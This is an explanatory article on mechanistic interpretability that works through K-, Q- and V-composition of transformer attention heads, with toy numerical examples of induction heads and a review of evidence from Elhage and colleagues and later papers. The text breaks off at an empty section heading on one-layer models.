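# How earlier attention heads feed later ones: K-composition, Q-composition and V-composition in transformers

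## How an attention head reads and writes

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer's attention heads move information from one position in a text to another. Heads are arranged in successive layers, and a head in a later layer works partly on the output of earlier heads. Researchers call this composition. It allows a model to run a procedure in steps. For example, one head marks each word with the identity of the word before it, and a later head uses those marks to find what followed the current word the last time it appeared. The three kinds of composition are K-composition, Q-composition and V-composition, named after the keys, queries and values that a head computes from its input.

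Most of this vocabulary comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. Their 2021 paper, *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, rewrites the standard transformer equations in an equivalent form that makes it easier to see which component feeds which. They did this for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computation a trained network performs. They write that much of the mathematics was implicit or explicit in earlier papers, and they single out one by Dong and colleagues that had already derived the same expansion of an attention network into paths. They see their own contribution as using this mathematics to reverse-engineer models.

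### A running sum at every position

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Interpretability researchers often study GPT-2 small, the smallest version of a model that OpenAI released in 2019. According to Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation page, it has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and takes at most 1,024 tokens at a time. Its tokenizer treats the space before a word as part of the word, so "Hello" is token 15496 at the start of a text and token 18435 after a space. A head that matches identical tokens may therefore not match those two.

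The model first turns each token into a vector, which in GPT-2 small is a list of 768 numbers. It looks up one vector for the token in an embedding matrix, looks up another for the position, and adds them. The result is the starting value of the residual stream at that position. Twelve layers follow. Each has an attention layer of 12 heads and then an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron), and both add their output to the vector that is already there. If $x^l$ is the residual stream as it enters layer $l$, then

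$$x^{\text{mid}} = x^l + \sum_h h(x^l), \qquad x^{l+1} = x^{\text{mid}} + m(x^{\text{mid}})$$

where the sum runs over the heads $h$ of that layer and $m$ is its MLP block. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the vector at each position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and those scores become the probabilities for the next token.

An MLP block acts on each position separately. It multiplies the vector there by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix. Only attention heads move information between positions. Elhage and colleagues put MLP blocks at two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, but they left these blocks out of the small models they analysed and called that a major weakness of their work. In a model without MLP blocks, like the ones in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits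 for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025), the residual stream at any layer is the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier heads. In a full model, the sum also includes the outputs of the earlier MLP blocks.

A component reads from the residual stream when it multiplies the stream's vector by one of its matrices, and it writes when it adds its result to that vector. The stream does no processing of its own, so whatever a head adds in layer 2 is still in the sum at layer 9 unless a layer in between has added its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this cancellation in MLP neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions, and in heads that attend mostly to their own position and write roughly the negative of what they read there.

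Some new models do not keep a single running sum. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model with four parallel residual streams at each position and learned mappings that mix them. The model in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) takes a weighted sum of earlier outputs and computes the weights for each token. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most interpretability methods assume one stream and do not transfer directly to several. The equations for composition hold without changes only for the standard design.

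### One head, step by step

A head reads from a source position and writes to a destination position. In GPT-2 small, as in most language models, the source can't come after the destination. The head has four weight matrices. $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ each shrink a vector of 768 numbers to one of 64, and $W_O$ expands a vector of 64 numbers back to 768.

1. The head computes a query from the destination, $q = W_Q\,x_{\text{dst}}$.
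2. It computes a key from every permitted source, $k = W_K\,x_{\text{src}}$.
3. It takes the dot product of the query with each key and divides by the square root of the head's size, which is 8 for a size of 64. This gives one score per source.
4. It applies the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides by the total. The resulting weights are positive and sum to one, and they form one row of the attention pattern $A$.
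5. It computes a value from every source, $v = W_V\,x_{\text{src}}$, and averages the values with the weights from step 4.
6. It multiplies that average by $W_O$ and adds the result to the residual stream at the destination.

The division in step 3 comes from *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the paper that introduced the transformer. Without the division, dot products did worse than another scoring method when the key vectors had many dimensions.

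In a toy example, the residual stream has three numbers per position and the head has size 1, so the division in step 3 changes nothing. $W_Q$ and $W_V$ each pick out the second number of a vector, $W_K$ picks out the first, and $W_O$ writes into the third. The destination is position 3, whose vector is (0, 1, 0), so the query is 1.

| Source | Vector | Key | Score | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
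| Position 1 | (2, 1, 0) | 2 | 2 | 0.665 | 1 |
| Position 2 | (1, 3, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.245 | 3 |
| Position 3 | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.090 | 1 |

The weighted average of the values is 0.665 × 1 + 0.245 × 3 + 0.090 × 1, or about 1.49. The head adds (0, 0, 1.49) to the stream at position 3, which becomes (0, 1, 1.49). Position 2 gets just over a third of the weight of position 1 but contributes slightly more to the output, because its value is three times as large. Attention weights alone can therefore be a misleading guide to how much each position contributes. The weights must sum to one even when no source is a good match. Elhage and colleagues found that in that case heads sometimes attend to certain tokens whose values are so small that the head adds almost nothing to the stream.

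In a trained model, individual coordinates don't have roles as clear as those in this example. Heads read and write along directions that mix many coordinates, and one could rotate the whole residual stream, and every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, without changing the model's behaviour.

### Where a head attends and what it moves

The query and key are only intermediate results, and one can multiply them out. Leaving aside the constant 8, which one can absorb into the weights, the score is

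$$\text{score} = (W_Q\,x_{\text{dst}})^T (W_K\,x_{\text{src}}) = x_{\text{dst}}^T\, W_{QK}\, x_{\text{src}}, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_K.$$

The same goes for the values. The attention weights are plain numbers, so it makes no difference whether the head applies $W_O$ before or after it averages, and its output at the destination is

$$h(x)_{\text{dst}} = \sum_{\text{src}} A_{\text{dst},\text{src}}\; W_{OV}\, x_{\text{src}}, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V.$$

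Two matrices now describe the whole head. The QK matrix determines where the head attends by giving a score for each pair of destination and source vectors. The OV matrix determines what the head moves by mapping a source vector to the vector the head writes if it attends fully to that source. In the toy case, $W_{QK}$ has a single 1 in row 2, column 1, so the score is the destination's second number times the source's first. $W_{OV}$ has a single 1 in row 3, column 2.

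Where a head attends can be separated from what it moves. Elhage and colleagues suggest imagining that we run a model once, record every attention pattern, then run it again with those patterns held fixed. In an attention-only model without normalization, the second run is a linear function of the input tokens. All of a head's nonlinearity is in the softmax, on the QK side. This is why an earlier head that changes *where* a later one attends has a different kind of effect from one that changes *what* it moves.

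The products are also more informative than the separate factors. Doubling $W_Q$ and halving $W_K$ changes every query and key but no attention score, so individual queries and keys have no fixed scale. In GPT-2 small, $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ are both 768 × 768, but each has a rank of at most 64, so a head can be sensitive to at most 64 independent directions of the residual stream through each of its inputs. The multiplied-out matrices are useful for analysis, but running a model with them would be far slower.

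Papers write these matrices differently. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) treats vectors as rows, whereas Elhage and colleagues treat them as columns. Its QK matrix is the same as theirs, but its OV matrix is the transpose, so a chain of OV matrices runs from left to right in layer order instead of right to left. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) writes the QK matrix as $W_Q W_K^T$ because its $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the transposes of those in Elhage and colleagues. GPT-2 encodes position by adding it to the embedding, but many newer models rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so $W_{QK}$ alone no longer determines the score.

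### From one layer to the next

The heads in a layer run in parallel, and each reads the residual stream as it enters the layer, so no head can use the output of another head in the same layer. The model then adds the heads' outputs. This gives exactly the same answer as the usual description of the transformer, in which the model concatenates the heads' results and multiplies them by one large output matrix, because that matrix can be split into blocks that each multiply one head's result.

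A head in any later layer reads a stream that contains those outputs, whether it sits in the next layer or ten layers on. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, and 9,504 pairs in which one head comes in an earlier layer than the other. (The usual names count layers and heads from zero, so L4H11 is head 11 of layer 4, which is the fifth layer.)

How strongly could one particular head affect another? Consider the key that a later head computes at some source position. It is $W_K\,x_{\text{src}}$, and since $x_{\text{src}}$ is a sum, the key is a sum too, with a part from the embedding and a part from each earlier component. The part from one earlier head is

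$$W_K^{\text{later}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{earlier}} \sum_{s} A^{\text{earlier}}_{\text{src},s}\; x_s$$

where $x_s$ is the stream that the earlier head read at position $s$. The product of matrices in front depends only on the weights, and nobody needs to run the model on any text to compute it. Elhage and colleagues call such products virtual weights: the input weights of a later layer times the output weights of an earlier one, as though the two had a direct connection. (A full model also normalizes the vector before each read, which rescales these parts.)

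Suppose the toy head is followed by a head in the next layer whose $W_K$ picks out the third number of a vector. The product is then (0, 1, 0), and the key at position 3 is 1.49, all of it from the toy head. If $W_K$ picks out the first number instead, the product is zero, because the toy head writes only into the third number. Nothing the toy head writes can then reach that key directly, whatever the input.

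If the product is zero, there is no direct link between the heads, but a large product shows only that a link is possible. The earlier head may write nothing of interest on most texts, or it may change the later head's scores too little to affect where that head attends. The product also misses indirect routes, in which an MLP block or a third head reads the earlier head's output and writes something new that the later head reads. Some overlap between heads is unavoidable, because a 768-dimensional stream has room for only 12 separate 64-dimensional subspaces and GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so a nonzero product alone is weak evidence of a link.

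The same calculation works for $W_Q$ and $W_V$, because a later head reads the stream through all three matrices. An earlier head's output can enter through one or more of them. In K-composition, it enters the later head's key at a source position, which changes how much attention that source gets. In Q-composition, it enters the query at the destination position, which changes which sources the later head attends to from there. In V-composition, it enters the value, which changes the information the later head moves without changing the attention pattern.

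## K-composition and Q-composition: changing where a later head attends

Both vectors in a head's score, $x_{\text{dst}}^T W_{QK}\,x_{\text{src}}$, include the output of earlier heads, so an earlier head can change the score through the source vector, the destination vector, or both.

### Four terms in one score

Take one earlier head and split each residual vector into two parts. Call what that head wrote at a position $D$, and call the rest of the stream there $e$. (In a two-layer attention-only model with a single head in its first layer, $e$ is just the embedding.) If $W$ is short for the later head's QK matrix, the score multiplies out to

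$$(e_{\text{dst}} + D_{\text{dst}})^T W (e_{\text{src}} + D_{\text{src}}) = e_{\text{dst}}^T W e_{\text{src}} + e_{\text{dst}}^T W D_{\text{src}} + D_{\text{dst}}^T W e_{\text{src}} + D_{\text{dst}}^T W D_{\text{src}}.$$

- $e_{\text{dst}}^T W e_{\text{src}}$ does not involve the earlier head. It is the score the later head would give if the earlier head had written nothing.
- $e_{\text{dst}}^T W D_{\text{src}}$ is the K-composition term. The earlier head wrote something at the source, and the later head's key at that position includes it.
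- $D_{\text{dst}}^T W e_{\text{src}}$ is the Q-composition term. The earlier head wrote something at the destination, and the later head's query includes it.
- $D_{\text{dst}}^T W D_{\text{src}}$ is the both-sides term. It depends on how well the earlier head's write at the destination matches its write at the source.

Suppose the stream has only two numbers per position, and the embedding fills the first while the earlier head writes into the second. The destination vector is (1, 1), the source vector is (2, 3), and

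$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ -1 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The term without the earlier head is 1 × 1 × 2 = 2. The K-composition term is 1 × 2 × 3 = 6, the Q-composition term is 1 × (−1) × 2 = −2, and the both-sides term is 1 × 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The four terms add up to 7.5, so the earlier head raised the score by 5.5, mostly through the key. The Q-composition term alone lowered the score by 2.

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, derives the split in this form and points out that it is exact, and that K- and Q-composition are parts of one sum rather than alternatives. A head runs at every position, so it writes at both the source and the destination. The later head's weights determine whether those writes affect where it attends. Since $D = W_{OV}^{\text{earlier}}\,u$, where $u$ is the average of the vectors that the earlier head attended to, K-composition works through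 the product $W_{QK}^{\text{later}} W_{OV}^{\text{earlier}}$ and Q-composition through $(W_{QK}^{\text{later}})^T W_{OV}^{\text{earlier}}$. If either product is zero, the corresponding term and the both-sides term vanish for every input.

Elhage and colleagues expand a whole first layer in the same way. With 12 heads in that layer, each vector has 13 parts, and a second-layer head's score has 13 × 13 = 169 terms. One term involves no earlier head, 12 are K-composition terms, and 12 are Q-composition terms. The other 144 have an earlier head on each side, either the same head or two different ones.

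In K-composition, the earlier head writes to the source position, often long before the destination token appears in the text, and every later position that scores this source uses the same key. In Q-composition, the earlier head writes to the destination position, which affects only what the later head attends to from that position. Replacing the earlier head's output at the source alone would therefore change the K-composition term but not the Q-composition term, and replacing it at the destination alone would do the reverse.

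The terms add up in the score but not in the attention weight. Suppose a head can attend to five sources, and a K-composition term gives one of them a score of 4. If the other four score 0, that source gets 93% of the attention. If one of the other four scores 8 instead, the source with a score of 4 gets less than 2%. The size of a term is therefore a poor guide to its effect unless one also knows the competing scores.

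Layer normalization complicates this analysis in a trained model. Elhage and colleagues explain that nearly all of it is a fixed operation that one can absorb into the weights. The remaining step divides each vector by the spread of its numbers. This scales $e$ and $D$ at a position by the same factor, so the terms of a score keep their proportions. But removing $D$ changes that factor, so it also changes the term that was supposed not to involve the earlier head.

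*Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) deals with the same obstacle when splitting first-layer keys into a part for position and a part for content. An additive approximation to the keys of six heads typically moved about 5% of the attention to other positions. This split differs from the one into $e$ and $D$, so the result only indirectly supports treating the parts as additive. Rotating queries and keys by position, as some models do, is less of a problem. The rotation depends only on the distance between the two positions, so $W$ becomes a different matrix for each distance and the four terms still add up to the score.

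### Induction by K-composition

An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. Take the sequence start, A, B, C, A, where "start" is a special first token. At position 5, the head should attend to B at position 3 and copy it, so the model predicts B next.

A single head that compares embeddings can find the earlier A, but it can't identify B as the token to attend to. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that two layers are needed because B and the second A share no information at first. An earlier head has to supply that shared information.

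In a toy version, the stream has a token block and a predecessor block, each with four slots, one for each of start, A, B and C. The embedding puts a 1 in the token block, in the slot for that position's token. The predecessor block starts empty. (The stream or the first head's queries and keys must also contain position, which the table leaves out.)

1. A previous-token head in the first layer attends from each position to the one before it. Its OV matrix copies the token block at the source into the predecessor block at the destination. Position 1 has nothing before it, so the head attends to position 1 itself and marks "start" as its own predecessor. This does no harm here.
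2. The induction head in the second layer compares the token block at the destination with the predecessor block at each source. Its QK matrix gives a score of 4 if they hold the same token and 0 otherwise.
3. The induction head's OV matrix copies the token block of whatever it attends to into the output.

From position 5, where the current token is A, the scores and weights are as follows.

| Source | Token | Predecessor | Score | Attention weight | Weight without the earlier head |
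|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | start | start | 0 | 0.017 | 0.2 |
| Position 2 | A | start | 0 | 0.017 | 0.2 |
| Position 3 | B | A | 4 | 0.932 | 0.2 |
| Position 4 | C | B | 0 | 0.017 | 0.2 |
| Position 5 | A | C | 0 | 0.017 | 0.2 |

The weight on B is $e^4/(e^4 + 4)$, or 54.6/58.6. (Here $e$ is the base of the exponential, not the embedding.) All of the score comes from the K-composition term. The induction head's QK matrix has no entries that compare one token block with another, so the term without the earlier head is zero. The matrix also doesn't read the predecessor block at the destination, so the previous-token head's write at position 5 doesn't affect the score.

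Removing the earlier head doesn't change the induction head's own weights, but it leaves every predecessor block empty, so every score is 0 and the attention spreads evenly. The induction head then writes 0.4 of A, which occurs twice, and 0.2 of each other token, so it favours the wrong token.

Elhage and colleagues explain how a head can attend to the previous position when position vectors are made of sine and cosine waves. Moving such a vector one position along is the same as multiplying it by a certain rotation matrix. A QK matrix that contains this rotation gives its highest score to the chosen offset, whatever position the head is attending from.

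It matters that the previous-token head writes into a separate block. If it wrote into the token block instead, position 3 would hold both B and A, and position 5 would hold both A and C. If the induction head then compared token blocks with the same weight of 4, position 5 would match itself on both tokens, score 8 and get about 95% of the attention, while B would get less than 2%. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) describes this separation as a remapping, in which the previous-token head turns a token's embedding into a second vector for the same token and the induction head matches against that vector. In a comment published with *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported the same arrangement in trained two-layer models. The earlier head copied tokens to a new subspace, and the induction head's QK matrix mapped them back to the usual embedding.

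Real previous-token heads are less precise than the one in the table. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, the head attended mainly to the previous token, but also somewhat to the current token and the one two back. If the toy head put 0.7 of its attention on the previous position and 0.3 on its own, the mark at position 3 would be 0.7 of A and 0.3 of B, and B's score would fall to 2.8. Positions 2 and 5 would each score 1.2, because their marks would include 0.3 of their own token, A. B would still get 66% of the attention and each A about 13%.

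The score a head needs also depends on the length of the text. A score of 4 yields 93% of the attention against four competitors but only 5% against 1,023, as in a full GPT-2 context. Reaching 93% there would take a score of about 9.5. A trained induction head therefore needs much larger scores than those in the example, or competitors with scores well below zero.

The induction head's attention pattern doesn't reveal any of this. It shows a strong link from the second A to B, but the A at position 2, which is the reason for the link, gets almost no attention. Elhage and colleagues use induction heads to illustrate how an attention pattern can be both informative and misleading. Someone who looked only at the previous-token head would also miss its purpose.

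Trained models learn the two steps in this order. In *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), for example, the previous-token heads are in layer 0 and the induction heads are in layer 1.

### The same result by Q-composition

Another solution for the same sequence has the earlier head work at position 5. Here the stream has a token block, a position block holding the position's own number, and a pointer block that starts empty.

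1. A duplicate-token head in the first layer attends from position 5 to the earlier A at position 2. Its OV matrix copies the position block into the pointer block, so the pointer block at position 5 now holds "2".
2. The later head's QK matrix gives a score of 4 to a source whose position is the pointer plus one, and 0 to all others.
3. Position 3 therefore scores 4 and gets 0.932 of the attention, and the later head copies B.

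As before, removing the earlier head leaves attention of 0.2 on every position. But the score now comes from $D_{\text{dst}}^T W e_{\text{src}}$. The pointer is at the destination, and the key at position 3 contains only that position's own number. What the duplicate-token head wrote at positions 1 to 4 doesn't affect the score, because the later head's keys don't read the pointer block.

Ji-An, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, set the two versions side by side in terms of queries, keys and values:

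| | K-composition version | Q-composition version |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier head matches | current position with the one after the source | current token with an identical earlier token |
| Earlier head copies | a token | a position |
| Write that matters | at B, the source | at the second A, the destination |
| Later head's query | current token | copied position |
| Later head's key | copied token | the source's own position |

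The K-composition version starts with a one-position shift, marking every position with the token before it even if nothing in the text repeats, and then searches for a match. The Q-composition version searches for the repeated token before shifting by one position.

The two versions behave differently once a token has occurred more than twice. In the sequence start, A, B, A, C, A, both B and C have followed A. With K-composition, B and C each score 4 and get 48% of the attention. With Q-composition, the duplicate-token head splits its attention between the two earlier A's, so the pointer is half "2" and half "4". B and C then score only 2 and get 39% each, and the four other positions share the remaining 21%. More repeats weaken the pointer further. The K-composition version avoids this problem because it doesn't average across the repeats before computing the scores.

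The duplicate-token head also has to avoid attending to its own position, which contains an A too. If it split its attention evenly between positions 2 and 5, the pointer would be half "2" and half "5", and B's share in the original five-token sequence would fall from 93% to 65%.

This version needs position information in the residual stream, in a form that an OV matrix can copy. GPT-2's residual stream contains it from the start. The models of Elhage and colleagues add position information only to the inputs of $W_Q$ and $W_K$, and rotary position encoding only rotates queries and keys, so neither puts it in the stream. In both designs a head can attend by position but can't copy it, because the values don't contain it.

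A model of that sort might still compute positions and write them into the stream. In *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024), a hand-built first block recovers each token's absolute position without any positional encoding, and two more layers then perform induction. The construction uses the recovered positions for a previous-token head rather than a pointer, but a pointer could use them too. It proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training would find them.

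*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* reports evidence of the pointer version in GPT-2. GPT-2 small has the components for it. *duplicate token neurons in the first layer of gpt 2* lists three first-layer heads that put almost all their attention on copies of the current token, though the attention of one of them, L0H1, falls off exponentially with distance. Wang and colleagues (2022) hypothesised that the model's duplicate-token heads copy the position of the earlier token, but they did not run all the checks needed to settle it.

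Ji-An and colleagues use the Q-composition version to link transformers to a model of human memory in which people recall lists of words through a slowly changing context. Remembering a word brings back the context in which it first appeared, and that context, which plays the role of the position vector, brings back the next word. Because neighbouring contexts overlap, people sometimes recall a word near the right one instead.

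Errors from a pointer made of overlapping position vectors should fall on neighbouring positions, whereas errors from a token match should fall on similar tokens. In GPT-2 small, L5H1 had the highest induction score in the test, and it gave higher attention scores to positions close to the earlier occurrence than to distant ones. This behaviour is consistent with a pointer, but a head that works mainly by K-composition might show it for other reasons.

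Q-composition can also carry information other than pointers. *Talking Heads* (2024) describes an example in GPT-2 small, in which the output of a set of inhibition heads enters the queries of later heads and steers their attention away from a repeated name.

### Cases that test the definitions

If an earlier head writes the same vector $c$ at every position, for instance because it always attends to the start token, its contribution to the later head's keys doesn't change where that head attends. The query is fixed for a given destination, so the K-composition term $e_{\text{dst}}^T W c$ is the same number for every source. Adding the same number to every score leaves the softmax weights unchanged, however large the number is. In the induction example, adding 3 changes the scores from 4 and 0 to 7 and 3, but the weights stay the same.

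The weights alone wouldn't show this. The composition score, which is the size of the product $W_{QK}^{\text{later}} W_{OV}^{\text{earlier}}$ divided by the sizes of the two matrices, may be large for such a pair. The score doesn't account for what the earlier head attends to, and here that attention makes the output constant.

The same constant write has no effect through K-composition but may have a large one through Q-composition, because the Q-composition term, $c^T W e_{\text{src}}$, varies with the source. For example, if $c$ matches full stops, the later head will attend more to full stops from every position.

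The difference arises because softmax depends only on the gaps between scores. For two sources $i$ and $j$, K-composition adds $e_{\text{dst}}^T W (D_i - D_j)$ to the gap, and Q-composition adds $D_{\text{dst}}^T W (e_i - e_j)$. K-composition can therefore change attention only if the earlier head writes different vectors at different sources. A single write at the destination is enough for Q-composition, as long as $D_{\text{dst}}^T W e_i$ varies across sources.

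A constant write does affect attention through the keys in two kinds of model. In a model with layer normalization, the constant changes the divisor by different amounts at different positions, which rescales the rest of each key. In a model with rotary encoding, the angle between a constant key and the query depends on the distance between their positions, so the constant can make the head attend more at some distances than others.

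The labels "K-composition" and "Q-composition" are harder to apply when an earlier head feeds both the keys and the queries of a later one. For example, a later head could compare the predecessor blocks at both ends, so that it attends from one token to others with the same predecessor. In the sequence start, A, B, C, A, D, it would attend from D back to B, since both follow an A, and it would also match D with itself. If the QK matrix gives such a match a score of 4, the entire score is in the both-sides term.

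This example involves both K-composition and Q-composition. Removing the previous-token head's write at B lowers B's score by 4, and so does removing its write at D. Removing both also lowers the score by 4, rather than 8, because the term needs both writes and disappears if either is missing. The earlier head's effect depends on the interaction between the two inputs, so dividing it into a share for keys and a share for queries makes no sense.

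Trained induction heads seem to use terms of this type to match more than one token. Elhage and colleagues suggest that some two-layer models develop a head that attends further back than the previous token to make this possible, and Scherlis reports that Redwood's induction heads also matched pairs of tokens. In the sequence start, A, B, C, D, B, E, A, B, the current token is the final B, and both C and E have followed an earlier B. Plain K-composition gives C and E a score of 4 each, and so 47% of the attention each. But the current B follows an A, as did the B before C, which should favour C.

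To use that, the model needs another first-layer head that marks each position with the token two places back. The previous-token head marks the final B with "A", which enters the query. The two-back head marks C with "A" and E with "D", and these marks enter the keys. If a match between the query's mark and a key's mark adds another 4, C scores 8 and E stays at 4, so C gets 98% of the attention. The previous-token head now contributes to both the keys, where it supplies the predecessor B at C and E, and the query, where it supplies A.

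Wang argues that the both-sides term doesn't need its own score. He applies the same kind of size measure to the matrix in that term and proves that the result can never exceed the pair's K-composition score or its Q-composition score. Across all 9,504 pairs in GPT-2 small, it was never more than 0.35 times the smaller of the two. That is a good reason not to search for both-sides links separately, since a pair with no one-sided link can't have a both-sides link.

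The both-sides term can still be large in a running model. The both-sides matrix contains the earlier head's OV matrix twice, and the measure divides by that matrix's size twice. If the earlier head writes vectors that are large compared with the rest of the stream, the both-sides term can be larger than either of the others. In the example with predecessor blocks at both ends, it made up the whole score.

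### Why one head cannot do the same

A single head that reads only embeddings cannot do what a composed pair does, whatever its weights. It scores a source with $e_{\text{dst}}^T M e_{\text{src}}$ for some fixed matrix $M$, so the score depends only on the tokens and positions at the destination and the source.

If the second token in the induction example changes from A to D, the sequence start, A, B, C, A becomes start, D, B, C, A. The current token, at position 5, is still A, and position 3 still holds B. The composed pair gives B about 55 times as much attention as the start token in the original sequence, but exactly as much in the altered one, because no token there follows an A.

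For a single head, the ratio between those two weights depends only on their two scores, and neither score involves position 2. The ratio is therefore the same in both sequences, whatever $M$ is, so no choice of fixed weights reproduces the pair. The same argument applies to the K-composition and Q-composition versions, because both respond to the change at position 2.

The pair's extra dependence on the text comes through $D$. In the K-composition term, $D_{\text{src}}$ brings in every position that the earlier head attended to from the source, and $D_{\text{dst}}$ does the same for the destination in the Q-composition term. In each term, the later head's score therefore compares the text at one end with a mixture of the positions that the earlier head attended to from the other end, weighted by the earlier head's attention pattern.

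For a perfect previous-token head, that pattern is the same for every text. A single layer could then produce the effect, but only if the architecture were changed so that each key also draws on the preceding token, since a standard head computes each key from one position only. Anthropic's researchers built "smeared key" models of this general sort so that transformers of any depth could express induction heads.

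There is no such shortcut for most earlier heads, because their attention depends on the content of the text. The duplicate-token head attends to position 2 in the example only because that position holds an A. Its attention weights come from one softmax and feed into the later head's scores, which go through a second softmax. Elhage and colleagues contrast this with V-composition, where two successive movements of information combine into one, so the pair behaves like one additional head.

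## Evidence that induction heads depend on K-composition

The toy example shows that K-composition can produce an induction head, but not that trained models work this way. Attention patterns alone can't show whether they do, because a head that works by Q-composition attends to the same token. Researchers have therefore examined the weights that join the two heads, altered the architecture, and removed parts of the circuit or supplied them ready-made. Nearly all the detailed work is on two-layer models without MLP blocks.

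### The first two-layer model

Elhage and colleagues described induction heads in 2021, after analyzing one small two-layer attention-only language model. They computed K-, Q- and V-composition scores between every first-layer head and every second-layer head, and subtracted the scores expected from random matrices of the same shapes. The only substantial composition was K-composition between several second-layer heads and a single first-layer head, which attended mainly to the previous token. Most heads in the model were not involved in any substantial composition.

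A software bug had distorted these scores. The corrected scores still show the link to the previous-token head, but two of the induction heads also read from a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens, so the circuit involves more heads than it first seemed to.

The researchers then ran the model on a sequence of randomly chosen tokens, repeated three times. In ordinary text, a head may attend to the right token only because that token is a plausible continuation. For example, a head that has learned that "Potter" often follows "Harry" could attend from "Harry" to any earlier "Potter" without checking what came before it. This shortcut doesn't work on random tokens, which are also very unlike the training data. The second-layer heads still attended to the token that had followed the current one in an earlier copy of the sequence.

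An induction head that used a position pointer in its query would pass this test too, but such a pointer would be hard to form in this model because its residual stream contains no position information. K-composition is therefore the natural explanation, and the weights provide a more direct check.

### Matching and copying in the weights

If the two-head account is right, two matrices should have a particular form. Each has one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary:

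$$M_{\text{match}} = W_E^T\, W_{QK}^{\text{ind}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, W_E, \qquad M_{\text{copy}} = W_U\, W_{OV}^{\text{ind}}\, W_E.$$

Here $W_E$ and $W_U$ are the embedding and unembedding matrices, and the labels mark the induction head and the previous-token head. Entry $(i, j)$ of the first matrix is the K-composition term when the current token is $i$ and the token before the source is $j$. Entry $(i, j)$ of the second matrix is how much the head raises the logit of token $i$ when it attends to token $j$. An induction head should have large positive numbers on both diagonals, because it attends to positions where the preceding token matches the current token and then raises the logit of the token it attends to.

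With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each matrix has about 2.5 billion entries, so Elhage and colleagues summarised the matrices by their eigenvalues. A matrix $M$ only rescales its eigenvector $v$, so $Mv = \lambda v$, where $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. If $\lambda$ is positive, a weighted group of tokens raises the scores of that same group. Matching and copying should therefore give mostly positive eigenvalues, whereas a random matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, and many complex ones.

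The summary statistic is the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their absolute values. For example, eigenvalues of 3, 2 and −1 give 4/6, or about 0.67. In the toy example, both matrices are multiples of the identity matrix, so both give exactly 1. In the trained model, all the induction heads were in the extreme corner of the plot, with strongly positive eigenvalues for both matrices.

Elhage and colleagues selected these heads for their high K-composition, then used the K-composition term to confirm what the heads did. They answer the objection that this is circular by pointing out that they selected the heads by the size of a matrix, whereas the test concerns its sign. Reversing the sign of every entry in the induction head's QK matrix would leave its composition score unchanged but make every positive eigenvalue of $M_{\text{match}}$ negative, so the head would avoid the token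 it ought to attend to. The software bug does not undermine this reply, because the faulty scores still measured only size.

The reply is convincing for the matching matrix. The copying matrix is weaker evidence, because copying is common. In the one-layer model from the same paper, which has no induction heads, 10 of 12 heads copied significantly by this measure.

Nor do positive eigenvalues guarantee that every token matches or copies itself. Take a vocabulary of two tokens and the matrix

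$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & -2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix has eigenvalues 1 and 2, so the statistic is 1, even though the first token lowers its own logit by 1. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge such cases and call positive eigenvalues strong evidence of copying "on average".

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* later compared heads' weights with their behaviour in small attention-only models. The heads that attended most reliably to the right token on repeated random sequences tended to have a larger sum of eigenvalues for the matching term, so a head's K-composition with previous-token heads predicted its behaviour fairly well.

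### An abrupt start in training

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* also followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. The researchers scored heads on repeated random tokens and compared the scores with in-context learning, which they defined as how much better a model predicts late in a text than early in it. They measured this as the loss at token 50 minus the loss at token 500, where the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token.

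In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly, after about 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. In the same window, the in-context learning score rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and then stayed there. A score of 0.4 means that the model gives the correct token, on geometric average, about 1.5 times as much probability at token 500 as at token 50. One-layer models never formed induction heads, and their in-context learning stayed low.

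We would expect this if an induction head depends on an earlier layer. But a second layer has other advantages, and the timing is only a correlation. Apart from a few runs on another dataset, models trained on the same data also saw it in the same order. For large models, the researchers thought the most compelling alternative explanation was that other kinds of composed heads form during the same period of training and account for part of the improvement.

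Induction heads now seem less important to in-context learning in general than the 2022 results suggested. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* introduces HAPAX, a training method that leaves out the loss on every token an induction head could predict. Models trained with it had fewer and weaker induction heads and went through no abrupt change, yet they still learned in-context tasks whose answers don't appear in the text. This doesn't affect the case for K-composition, which concerns how induction heads work rather than what else relies on them.

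### Giving a one-layer model the missing information

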